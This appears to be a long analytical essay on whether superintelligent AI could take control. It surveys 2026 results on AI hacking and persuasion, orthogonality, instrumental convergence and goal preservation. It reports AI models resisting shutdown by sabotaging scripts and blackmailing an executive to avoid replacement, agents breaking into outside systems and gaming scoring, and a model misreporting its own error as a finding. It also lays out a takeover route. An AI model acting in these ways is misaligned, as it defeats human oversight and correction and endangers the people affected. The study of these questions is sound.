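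Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive research, and AISI did not plant a way in. The models started on a machine with network access but no login details, and had to obtain an encoded administrator password from the research part of the network. They devised experiments, combined what they learned from different systems and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168.

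*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favoured the attackers. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Automatic protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. One of Windows' main defences was off for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services sooner than AISI intended. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. However, AISI thinks better tools, larger budgets or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

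Real targets are still harder. The security company Irregular tested whether GPT-6 Astra could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. It solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the elite ones (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). AI can do skilled hacking for the price of a hotel room, which is already a serious danger. But a decisive advantage would require beating alert defenders, many with AI of their own, in enough places at once that they could not recover.

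### Persuasion

AI also beats expert persuaders in written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with nearly 7,000 people that compared AI models with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more. When asking people to donate part of a £1 payment to a charity, AI increased giving by about three times as much as the canvassers did.

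The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. In Bostrom's terms, the experiment found superhuman speed but no sign of superhuman quality. Outside an experiment, though, nothing forces an AI to slow down, so people arguing with one would still be at a disadvantage.

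Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Persuasion also depends on having a chance to argue. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, it covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved support by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. One openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 percentage points. The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to argue, and 40 percent of the people assigned to it never had a conversation that mentioned the policy, even after the researchers added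 features to steer them towards economic topics.

Velez and colleagues have good evidence that a chatbot can't sway a whole electorate by slipping remarks into ordinary conversations. But an AI seeking power might only need to win over a dozen people with access to money, computers or weapons, and it could spend months on each of them. Neither experiment tests that, and offers of money or threats might work better than arguments.

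### Ordinary professional work

The same generation of models, however, fell short when Epoch AI tested them on Epoch's own work. Staff marked the models against the requirements they would apply to a colleague, with 100 percent meaning that Epoch could safely hand over the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models averaged 65 percent in the October round. Every piece of work would have gone back for revision if a person had submitted it.

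Some of the mistakes were basic. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Claude Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that needs judgement.

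In the November round that Hong reported, the models still fell short of the staff standard, but two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The best average rose to 82 percent, achieved by Claude Fable 5.2. That is a large gain in a few weeks, but two rounds are too few to establish a trend, and the last few requirements may be the hardest to meet. Epoch had already dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time.

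AI scores on freelance work are also low but rising quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI's work on real paid projects, such as architecture and animation, is at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, met that standard on 15.8 percent of projects. The best score when the test first came out was 2.5 percent.

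### What the uneven profile implies

Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. If progress stays this uneven, AI may never pass people in everything at once. It could be far ahead of people at mathematics and hacking for years while its charts still weren't good enough for an ordinary office.

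This weakens the argument in one way, because taking power would be open-ended work. An AI would have no automatic way to check whether its plan was succeeding, and one that mistakes its own set-up error for a discovery would be bad at carrying out such a plan. A single weak step can make a whole plan likely to fail. If nine steps each succeed 99 percent of the time and a tenth succeeds 10 percent of the time, the plan works about 9 percent of the time.

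But software can try again. Twenty independent attempts at the same plan would have about an 85 percent chance of succeeding at least once, provided nobody noticed the failures and acted on them. An AI with serious weaknesses would therefore be much less dangerous to a society that investigates near misses than to one that ignores them.

The profile also shows that AI can become dangerous in one field before it is an AGI. A government that waited until AI outperformed people in every domain would act too late to protect its networks.

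### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

Skill at mathematics, charm and military judgement may have little in common, in which case "more intelligent" does not mean "better at everything". Computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both co-authors of the DeepMind report, devised a measure that does turn intelligence into one number:

Υ = Σ 2^(−*K*) × *V*.

The sum runs over every task that a computer could simulate. *V* is how well the system does on a task, and *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simple tasks count for more. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program. Υ is also an average, so a system could have a much higher Υ than any person and still be worse at negotiating. The formula shows that one can define general intelligence, but it does not show that particular abilities rise together.

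Premise 3 doesn't require intelligence to be a single quantity if skill at AI research can produce the other skills. An AI that can train models could train one to negotiate, as long as it could tell good negotiating from bad. This is much more plausible for skills with quick, clear feedback, such as hacking, than for skills such as guiding a country through a crisis, and the same is true of tasks within AI research. Skill at AI research can therefore produce other skills, but some more easily than others, and the 2026 results show the same pattern.

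### Limits that intelligence does not remove

Some systems cannot be predicted far ahead, however clever the predictor, because small measurement errors grow. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only 20 days, and measuring it a million times more precisely would extend it by 40. Economies and wars contain similar instabilities, and people who react to a forecast can make it wrong. An AI therefore could not calculate the course of a war in advance, but it could still gain a large advantage by reacting within seconds and preparing for more possibilities than its opponents.

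The speed of experiments, factories and institutions also limits progress, a point central to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*. Chemical reactions take time, and so does setting the concrete for a new factory. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept much of this. They expect fast progress in mathematics and computer science and slower progress in particle physics and drug development. As an example of institutional delay, they note that the American drug regulator met about the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. One possible reason is a rule that requires 15 days' public notice.

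Slow institutions would hold back an AI that needed their approval, but they would also hold back the people trying to respond to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold speed-up in technology to living from 1925 to 2025 while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In that comparison, committees would fall behind inventions more often than they would delay them.

People who use AI are also more capable. Genewein and colleagues call human performance a moving target for this reason, and fix their own comparison at the technology of 2010. If defenders have AI as good as the attacker's, superiority over unaided people matters much less. This objection is a good one, but it has limits. Defenders must be able to trust their AI, and a person who approves each step slows it down. Learning from AI may not be enough. After two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that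 had beaten them, the elite debaters in Hackenburg's experiments improved by only 1 point, which could have been chance.

### Developing a drug

Drug development is an example of how these limits combine. The times below are illustrative round numbers, and the third column gives the times for a hypothetical AI far better than any human scientist.

| Step | Usual time | With the AI | What still takes time |
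|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target in the body and designing a molecule | 3 years | 1 month | Little, if the existing data are good enough |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 2 years | 1 year | Cells grow and animals react at their own pace |
| Trials in people | 6 years | 4 years | Finding patients and waiting to see whether they improve |
| Regulator's review | 1 year | 6 months | Notice periods, meetings and questions |
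| Total | 12 years | About 5.6 years | |

The design step becomes 36 times faster, but the whole process becomes only about twice as fast. Making the AI a thousand times cleverer would save at most another month on design. To save more, it would have to replace some of the tests with accurate simulations, and nobody can yet simulate a human body well enough to do that.

More intelligence would also help by raising the share of drugs that succeed in human trials, which the table leaves out. Suppose one in ten now succeeds, and better design raised that to five in ten. The same number of trials would then produce five times as many drugs. A permanent increase of that size could transform medicine, even though each drug would still take years to reach patients.

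Much of the delay in medicine exists to protect patients. Someone developing a weapon doesn't have to prove it is safe, recruit volunteers or wait for a regulator, and an AI indifferent to people would have no reason of its own to do so. Physical tests and manufacturing would still take time, but the pace of medicine is a poor guide to how slowly dangerous technology would arrive.

### How much superiority the argument needs

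The argument doesn't depend on an AI outperforming people in every domain. An AI that was bad at poetry, plumbing and raising children could still take control if it could obtain money and computers, get people or machines to act for it, and carry out a long plan despite opposition. It would need all three abilities together. An excellent hacker with no physical help can do enormous damage, but people can disconnect machines, restore backups and arrest accomplices.

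At the end of 2026, AI is strongest at the remote technical work that could bring it money and computers. It can persuade strangers who agree to talk, though nobody has measured how well it could recruit people to act against their own side. It is weakest at long, open-ended work, where its errors often go uncorrected. Progress on that kind of work would do more to make premise 3 credible than another famous proof would. Premise 3 is also easier to satisfy if people voluntarily put AI in charge of factories, weapons and public services, because it would not have to outperform anyone to get them.

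## Why indifference could be enough for catastrophe

Premise 4 is that a superintelligent AI may be indifferent to people unless its developers make it care about them, and that this indifference is enough to cause catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that an AI could cause catastrophe without being conscious or hostile, but stress that the argument is conditional, because a capable AI would not necessarily seek power or resist people who intervene. The dispute is about which goals an AI would have and how far it would go to achieve them.

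### One instruction, four kinds of AI

Suppose a government puts a superintelligent AI in charge of a valley and tells it to maximise computing capacity there. A town of 50,000 people stands on some of the best land, and the AI can clear the town or build around it. Let *g* be the extra computing capacity the AI would gain by clearing the town, and let *w* be the weight the residents have in its goals, in the same units. The AI clears the town if *g* > *w*.

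| Kind of AI | *w* | Clearing gains 5 units | Clearing gains 1 unit | Clearing loses 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | Clears | Clears | Spares |
| Malicious | −10 | Clears | Clears | Clears |
| Weakly concerned | 2 | Clears | Spares | Spares |
| Obedient to one owner | Set by the owner | Owner decides | Owner decides | Owner decides |

The AI could clear the town without violence. It might buy up the houses, or take the river for cooling and wait for people to leave. Unlike a malicious AI, an indifferent one would then leave them alone unless it needed the next valley too.

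Clearing the town might reduce capacity if, for example, the residents maintain the machines. The indifferent AI would then behave just like a considerate one until robots could do the maintenance. Bostrom (2012) makes the same point in *The Superintelligent Will* about an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It might cooperate with people while that produced more digits, and destroy them once it expected to get more that way. Good behaviour from an AI that needs people is therefore poor evidence that it cares about them.

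The obedient AI is a separate problem, because it would do whatever its owner wanted, including stopping. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, warns that once the method for building a dangerous AI is widely available, a few people who want to kill could be enough to cause a catastrophe. That danger would remain even if developers could give an AI exactly the goals they chose. Bengio also describes a case similar to the valley, but much larger. An AI might turn most of the planet into computing infrastructure to achieve a goal people had set, and incidentally destroy humanity.

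### Almost any goal with almost any intelligence

The indifferent AI in the valley has a *w* of zero, and defenders of premise 4 need to show that a superintelligence could be like that. Bostrom argues that it could, because almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake). He calls this the orthogonality thesis. If he is right, knowing how intelligent an agent is tells you almost nothing about its final goals.

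Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. That skill is useful for any goal, including counting the grains of sand on a beach. He allows a few exceptions to the idea that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. A very simple system could not have a very complicated goal, and an intelligent one that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Neither exception rules out a superintelligence that is indifferent to people.

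The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, and critics complain that people use it as if it showed what is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. Developers don't pick goals at random, and an AI trained to help doctors is more likely to end up with the goal of helping doctors than of counting sand. This is a good objection to inferring a high probability of disaster from orthogonality alone. Premise 4 is only that an AI "may" be indifferent, but its defenders still need some reason to think that training could fail to produce the intended goal.

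*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes two ways training can fail to give a system the goal its developers intended. In reward mis-specification, developers reward something that differs from what they want. One simulated agent was rewarded when it saw few dry tomato plants, so it learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward is right, but the system learns a different goal that happened to fit the training. An agent that learned to open chests with keys also came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

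Thorstad accepts that training will sometimes go wrong like this, but doubts that it would go wrong by enough to cause a catastrophe. An AI that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. A catastrophic AI would have to care far too little about people losing power, or care so much about something else that this outweighed their loss. In the valley, this means *w* must be smaller than *g*. The agents with the bucket and the keys were also very simple systems, so they are weak evidence about a superintelligence.

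### Why different goals call for the same means

An AI that gives people no weight might still leave them alone. The second support for premise 4 is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same instrumental goals. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of this claim in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

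In a March 2008 talk, Omohundro gave the example of a robot whose goal is to play chess. It can't play if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More computers would help it play better, so it also has a reason to take them, and its goal doesn't include avoiding harm to people. Omohundro expected that, without careful design, the robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*).

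Bostrom lists five convergent instrumental goals: staying in operation, keeping one's present final goals, becoming more intelligent, getting better technology and acquiring resources. Even a modest final goal can make unlimited resources useful. An AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using more resources to check the count, because each check makes success slightly more certain. It would stop only if checking had a drawback that mattered to its goals or if another action served them better.

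Yudkowsky summed up the result in a 2008 remark that Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, quotes. An AI may neither love nor hate people, but their bodies contain atoms that it could put to another use. Spelled out, the route from indifference to harm has five steps:

1. The AI has a final goal that gives human welfare no weight.
2. Land, energy and computers would help it reach that goal, and so would staying in operation.
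3. People occupy the land, use the energy and can switch the AI off.
4. The AI can take what it needs and prevent people from stopping it.
5. Nothing the AI cares about makes taking it too costly.

If all five premises are true, people lose their land, their energy and their power to intervene, even though the AI is never hostile to them. Orthogonality supports premise 1 by showing that it is possible, and instrumental convergence supports premise 2. Premise 4 requires the superiority in premise 3. Writers often leave out premise 5, although it can easily be false. Bostrom himself notes that collecting more resources may not be worthwhile for an AI without easy ways to gather and use them, and that rivals of similar strength complicate the reasoning in ways nobody fully understands.

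Even if every step in the chain happens, the result may be less severe than extinction. People live all over the world and can adapt, so Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone predicting extinction must explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail. They distinguish extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but never regain control of their future. The valley example shows how an AI could displace a town, but it would need a much greater advantage to displace everyone.

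### Whether a superintelligence would discover morality

Many people feel that something clever enough to run the world would realise that destroying a town for the sake of computers is wrong. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, sets out what would have to be true for that realisation to protect anyone. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, lists three conditions:

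- There are objective moral truths.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
- Any such agent that knows them will act on them.

Philosophers dispute all three conditions. Someone who gave the first a 50 percent chance, and each later one a 50 percent chance if the earlier ones held, would put the chance of all three at 12.5 percent. That chance would reduce the risk but not remove it, as Häggström also concludes.

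For a superintelligence's discovery of moral truth to protect people, that truth would also have to favour keeping them alive. If pleasure were the only good and more were always better, a superintelligence that acted on this might turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are very unlikely to be the best design. In his 2014 book, Bostrom suggested a compromise for this case, in which people would keep the Milky Way and everything else would go to producing pleasure.

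Bostrom also replies that even if moral truths are real and motivate anyone who fully understands them, an AI could be excellent at planning and still lack the faculty needed to understand them that way. *The domain of orthogonality*, another forum post, disagrees, arguing that if moral truths are self-motivating, they rule out a large part of the range of goals that intelligent agents could have. Who is right depends on whether an AI could be superhuman at predicting and influencing people without understanding morality in a way that motivates it. Nobody knows, but a person can predict very well what a devout neighbour will do on a holy day without sharing the faith.

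### The charge that "intelligence" has two meanings

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. In the claim that superintelligent AI would escape human control, it means general intelligence, like that of people but greater. In the claim that intelligence can go with any goal, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. If they are right, the argument is invalid because its premises are about different kinds of intelligence.

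Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout the argument. If intelligence is general, they say, it includes the ability to reflect on goals. People brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether the counting was worthwhile, so a superintelligence should be able to question its goals too. If intelligence is only instrumental, the AI resembles a chess program, which plays brilliantly but cannot consider anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider the wider world, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why it would do that without also reflecting on its goals.

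Müller and Cannon give the example of an improved version of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. On the standard view, the improved version could work out that robbing a bank would let it bribe its opponent, or that killing everyone would improve its chances of winning, but it couldn't come to think that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit on its reasoning arbitrary.

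Häggström replies that no such boundary is needed. The Go player could consider every thought on the list, including the moral ones, and reject the moral ones because its only standard for what is better is how many games it wins. It would use the same standard to decide whether preserving ecosystems is a better goal than winning at Go, so it would usually keep its goal. Häggström describes exceptions, such as a more powerful AI offering it a large reward for changing.

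This reply answers the charge of ambiguity, because the ability to plan across the whole world is enough for both halves of the argument. But it assumes an AI with one clear final goal. Häggström suggests that people revise their goals partly because they don't know exactly what those goals are, and the same may well be true of a trained model. If it had many loosely held aims, reflection could change which ones it acted on. That would make its behaviour harder to predict, and the change would not necessarily favour people.

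Müller and Cannon reject the standard argument but accept something close to the weak conclusion. They say that they could be wrong, that badly designed instrumental AI could still do very great damage, and that the existential risk is worth investigating because so much is at stake.

### Useful to have and worth pursuing

Gallow and Thorstad instead attack instrumental convergence, beginning with Bostrom's inference from "resources would help most agents reach their goals" to "most agents are likely to pursue resources". Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but isn't trying to become a billionaire, because the money wouldn't be worth the effort. Thorstad would find money useful but wouldn't rob a bank, because other things matter too. Thorstad adds that an agent that does pursue power may not pursue it to the point of catastrophe, just as most people want a salary without wanting to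 rule the world.

An obvious answer is that a superintelligence could get resources with so little downside that it would have no reason to hold back. Gallow objects that a downside is anything the agent doesn't want. Saying that the downside would be small therefore already assumes something about the agent's desires, which orthogonality was supposed to leave open.

Gallow tests the inference by imagining an AI whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Given any two available acts, the AI is as likely to prefer the first as the second, even if one preserves its life and the other ends it. Gallow does find that the AI's top choice is more likely to be an act that leaves less to chance, preserves its desires, or gives it more choices later. But Gallow finds no general lean toward survival, self-improvement, technology or resources, and concludes that the three tendencies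 give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

The result about pairs of acts weakens the argument less than it seems to. Suppose an AI has ten plans, each equally likely to suit its desires best, and nine of them start with acquiring more computers. In any pair of plans, either is equally likely to be the better one, yet there is a 90 percent chance that the best of the ten starts with acquiring more computers. Gallow's finding about later choices partly reflects this effect. Whether real plans are grouped this way depends on the situation, and Gallow reasonably concludes that more careful empirical work would help more than further speculation.

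Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a theorem that relies on the same kind of counting. They study an agent that moves between states, receives a reward in each and acts to get the most reward over time. For example, the agent might be able to either switch off, which leads to one permanent state, or stay on and settle in any of three rooms. There are 24 ways to assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four end states. One of the rooms is best in 18 of them, and switching off is best in the other six.

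The theorem generalises this example. If the states reachable by one act include a copy of those reachable by another, at least as many reshufflings of the rewards favour the first act as favour the second. Being switched off usually leaves an agent with only one state, so for most rewards the best policy avoids it. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

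Thorstad shows that the counting depends heavily on how one divides up the outcomes. If the single "off" state is replaced with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep in a thousand different ways and can never leave, the same theorem implies that most rewards favour counting sheep forever. If that seems absurd because any sensible agent would treat the thousand states as practically the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent would do. Developers could also add such states deliberately, which makes the danger in the theorem look easy to avoid.

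Thorstad also objects that reshuffling rewards reveals little about any particular AI, because an agent acts on the values it has, and training does not assign those values by shuffling them. Turner and colleagues admit in a footnote that reward functions only sometimes describe a trained agent's goals. In the 2022 follow-up *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli concede that the real world is not fully observable and that trained agents need not come close to maximising reward. They extend the result to many decision-makers that do not act optimally but that a designer can direct toward different goals. This removes the unrealistic assumption of optimality but leaves open which goals developers will actually produce.

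*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the original claim. Some options can't be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a smuggler would get more use out of controlling a port than a university, while a scholar would prefer the university. In such cases, instrumental convergence predicts nothing. But an agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome it could have brought about without it, so having that power is at least as good whatever the agent wants. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict more about agents with a real chance of near-absolute power.

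The instrumental argument is strongest for a superintelligence close to a decisive advantage and weakest for the AI of 2026, which has no chance of gaining one. Even for the superintelligence, the argument shows only that power would serve its goals at least as well as anything else would. An AI that also cared about people would weigh harm to them against the benefits of power.

### How little concern might be enough

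If an AI cared about people even slightly, that might be enough to stop it from killing them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare powerful AI to nation-states. A state that seeks power doesn't destroy every other state, perhaps partly because it gives at least modest weight to the welfare of people abroad. Instrumental convergence might likewise lead an AI to seek power without driving humans to extinction.

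Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. An AI that could build freely in space would give up almost nothing by leaving Earth its sunlight, so a tiny *w* would be enough for it to do so. But an AI whose whole industry is still on Earth competes with people for land and electricity. Sparing people could mean giving up a large share of everything it has, and it might have to decide whether to do so at that stage.

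The risk that people pose to the AI could matter even more. If leaving them free gives them a one-in-a-million chance of stopping the AI and taking all its resources, its expected loss is a millionth of those resources, about 2,000 times as much as the sunlight. But the AI could deal with this risk by disarming people instead of killing them. Slight concern for people might therefore leave them alive but without control, which Sienicki and Sienicki would still count as an existential outcome if it were permanent.

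An AI could also care about the wrong thing. If it valued people's existence but not their freedom or happiness, it could meet its goal by keeping a small population in captivity. Bengio makes a related point about companies, whose goal of profit usually fits fairly well with what society wants. The more powerful a company is, the more easily it finds cases where the two differ, such as pollution that the law has not yet banned. Similarly, a slight misalignment that does little damage in a weak AI system could do much more in a very powerful one.

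The slight-concern argument therefore weakens the case for extinction more than the case for catastrophe. If trained AIs commonly have modest concern for people and can spare them with little sacrifice, many people may survive. Defenders of premise 4 can still reply that the survivors would depend on the goodwill of an AI they could not influence.

### Models that learn from human writing

Early discussions often imagined programmers who had to write down an AI's goal precisely, such as curing cancer as fast as possible. Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist, used that goal to show the danger. In his example, the AI gives tumours to every living person because this is the quickest way to test treatments. Today's language models, by contrast, learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of concern for people.

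Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, and asked whether it would infect everyone. It refused at once, on the grounds that its purpose was to save lives. Thorstad argues that such a model doesn't need a perfect formula, because it understands what people mean by a goal and what else they care about. This is a strong objection to scenarios where a superintelligence takes its instructions absurdly literally.

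But the exchange tested what the model would say about a hypothetical case, not what it would do if it had the means to carry out the plan. An AI may understand human values and still not act on them, like the Go player that considers every moral thought. The objection works only if training gives a model human concerns as well as knowledge of them, and those concerns are strong enough to outweigh its task when the two conflict.

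*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), an Anthropic study, tested such a conflict by giving 16 models from several developers access to email at fictional companies. In one version, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96 percent of runs. The researchers designed the scenario to make blackmail an obvious way out, so the rate is weak evidence of how often models would do this in ordinary work. The experiment does show that a model can recognize a moral objection and act against it, since some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and did it anyway.

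Human writing also contains villains. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user. The examples had nothing to do with views about people, yet the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 percent of a set of unrelated questions, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. This resembles malice more than indifference. A model that has learned many human characters may fail by taking on a bad one, a possibility that the example of the single-minded sand-counter leaves out.

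### What tests of present models can establish

*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models resist being switched off, as the chess robot would. The researchers gave models a series of simple problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models sabotaged the shutdown script even when explicitly told not to interfere with it, in some cases up to 97 percent of the time.

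This behaviour fits Omohundro's argument, but unclear instructions can also produce it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) repeated an early version of the experiment in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* and found that the models complied once the instructions said that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task. Much of the early resistance therefore probably came from conflicting orders. An AI that disables an off switch because it thinks the job comes first could be as dangerous to the town in the valley as one that wants to stay on, but clarifying instructions is far easier than changing what an AI wants.

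In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into another company's systems. METR judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. That is an instrumental goal, and it requires no hostility to anyone.

Developers can also correct some of the failures they find. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic in August 2026. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is evidence against the view that every unwanted tendency will resist correction.

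However, the agents had a clear score to improve for each failure. A hidden goal that affects an AI's behaviour only when it has a chance to take control would give developers no such score beforehand. A capable model might also recognise a test and behave well during it. The experiment is therefore better evidence about faults that developers can measure than about the ones premise 4 mainly concerns.

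Even honest testing cannot rule out rare failures, which matter when the stakes are high. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 at 95 percent confidence, so a million similar decisions could include about 300 failures. That calculation assumes that the decisions resemble the tests, which they would not if the model had since become far more capable and gained control of factories or weapons.

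In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

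If a model poses little risk only because its capabilities are limited, that gives no assurance about a superintelligence, which by definition would not have those limits. Developers would need evidence that a superintelligence's goals gave people enough weight, or safeguards that worked even if its goals did not. METR did not find that Anthropic had enough of either for models far weaker than a superintelligence.

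## Whether an AI's goals would survive its own rewriting

Building a first AGI that cares about people would not refute premise 4, because the danger comes from the superintelligence many generations later, and its goals might be different. If the first AGI is indifferent to people, they might still avoid catastrophe by correcting the fault in a later version. It is hard to make good goals permanent while keeping bad ones correctable, because whatever makes an AI keep good goals through every rewrite would also make it keep bad ones.

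### Judging a rewrite by present goals

Suppose an AI's only goal is to prevent deaths from malaria, and it now prevents 100,000 a year. One rewrite would make it faster, so that it prevented 150,000. Another would keep its speed but change its goal to publishing papers about malaria, and it would then prevent 20,000 deaths as a by-product. The AI accepts the first rewrite and rejects the second, even though the paper-writing version would be content with its new goal, because the present version makes the choice and judges each rewrite by how many deaths it would prevent.

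This argument for goal preservation, which Omohundro made in his work on basic drives, assumes that the AI foresees what a rewrite will do and judges the result by its present goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out what happens when those assumptions fail. In their model, every action has two parts. One part affects the world, and the other sets the agent's next policy (its rule for choosing actions) or its next utility function, which scores each step from 0 to 1. Later scores count for less, by a discount factor γ. A perfect score at every step is therefore worth

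1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

which is 10 if γ is 0.9.

Their example is an AI that plays chess through a text interface and is supposed to maximise its reward for winning. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that scores every situation as 1. Suppose that it now averages 0.5 a step, worth 5 in total, and that after the rewrite it would move carelessly and win nothing. Its decision depends on how its designers told it to calculate value:

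| Type of agent | Scores the future by | Expects later moves to come from | Value of no rewrite | Value of the rewrite | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Either version | 5 | 10 | Rewrites its goal |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present version | 5 | 5 | Could do either |
| Realistic | Its present goal | The rewritten version | 5 | 0 | Refuses |

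Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent can do no better than give itself a perfect score. In the worst case, it would then care only about surviving to enjoy that score, and would resist anyone trying to restore its old goal. An ignorant agent might damage itself by accident because it doesn't consider how a rewrite would affect its later behaviour. Everitt and colleagues also prove that every version a realistic agent turns itself into will serve the original goal as well as the original agent would have.

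*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved a similar result for an agent that rewrites itself only when this brings a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues dropped that condition, so their result also covers an agent that chooses arbitrarily between equally good options.

The theorem is a weak guide to trained models because it assumes an explicit utility function and full knowledge of what each rewrite does, and they have neither. Even a realistic agent, which would refuse to change its goal, might cheat by altering the chess program to report wins.

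A realistic agent also resists correction. If its designers got the utility function slightly wrong, it has the same reason to block their repair as to reject any other change to its goals. It might switch off its ability to learn what people value if further learning would change what it pursues. Goal preservation therefore works against corrigibility, which is researchers' term for an AI's willingness to accept correction.

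### The Löbian obstacle

To preserve its goals, an AI must also be able to trust its successor's reasoning. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, asked whether an AI that acts only on proof, as the Gödel machine does, could approve a successor built on the same principles. The design would then repeat from one generation to the next, like tiles on a floor.

Call the AI A, its successor B, and their shared axioms and proof rules T. Neither of them takes an action until it has proved in T that the action is safe. The difficulty arises in five steps:

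1. B will be cleverer than A, so A cannot list B's future actions and check each one. It needs a general proof that whatever B does will be safe.
2. A can prove that B acts only on proofs in T. So if B takes an action, T proves that the action is safe.
3. A must then get from "T proves that the action is safe" to "the action is safe".
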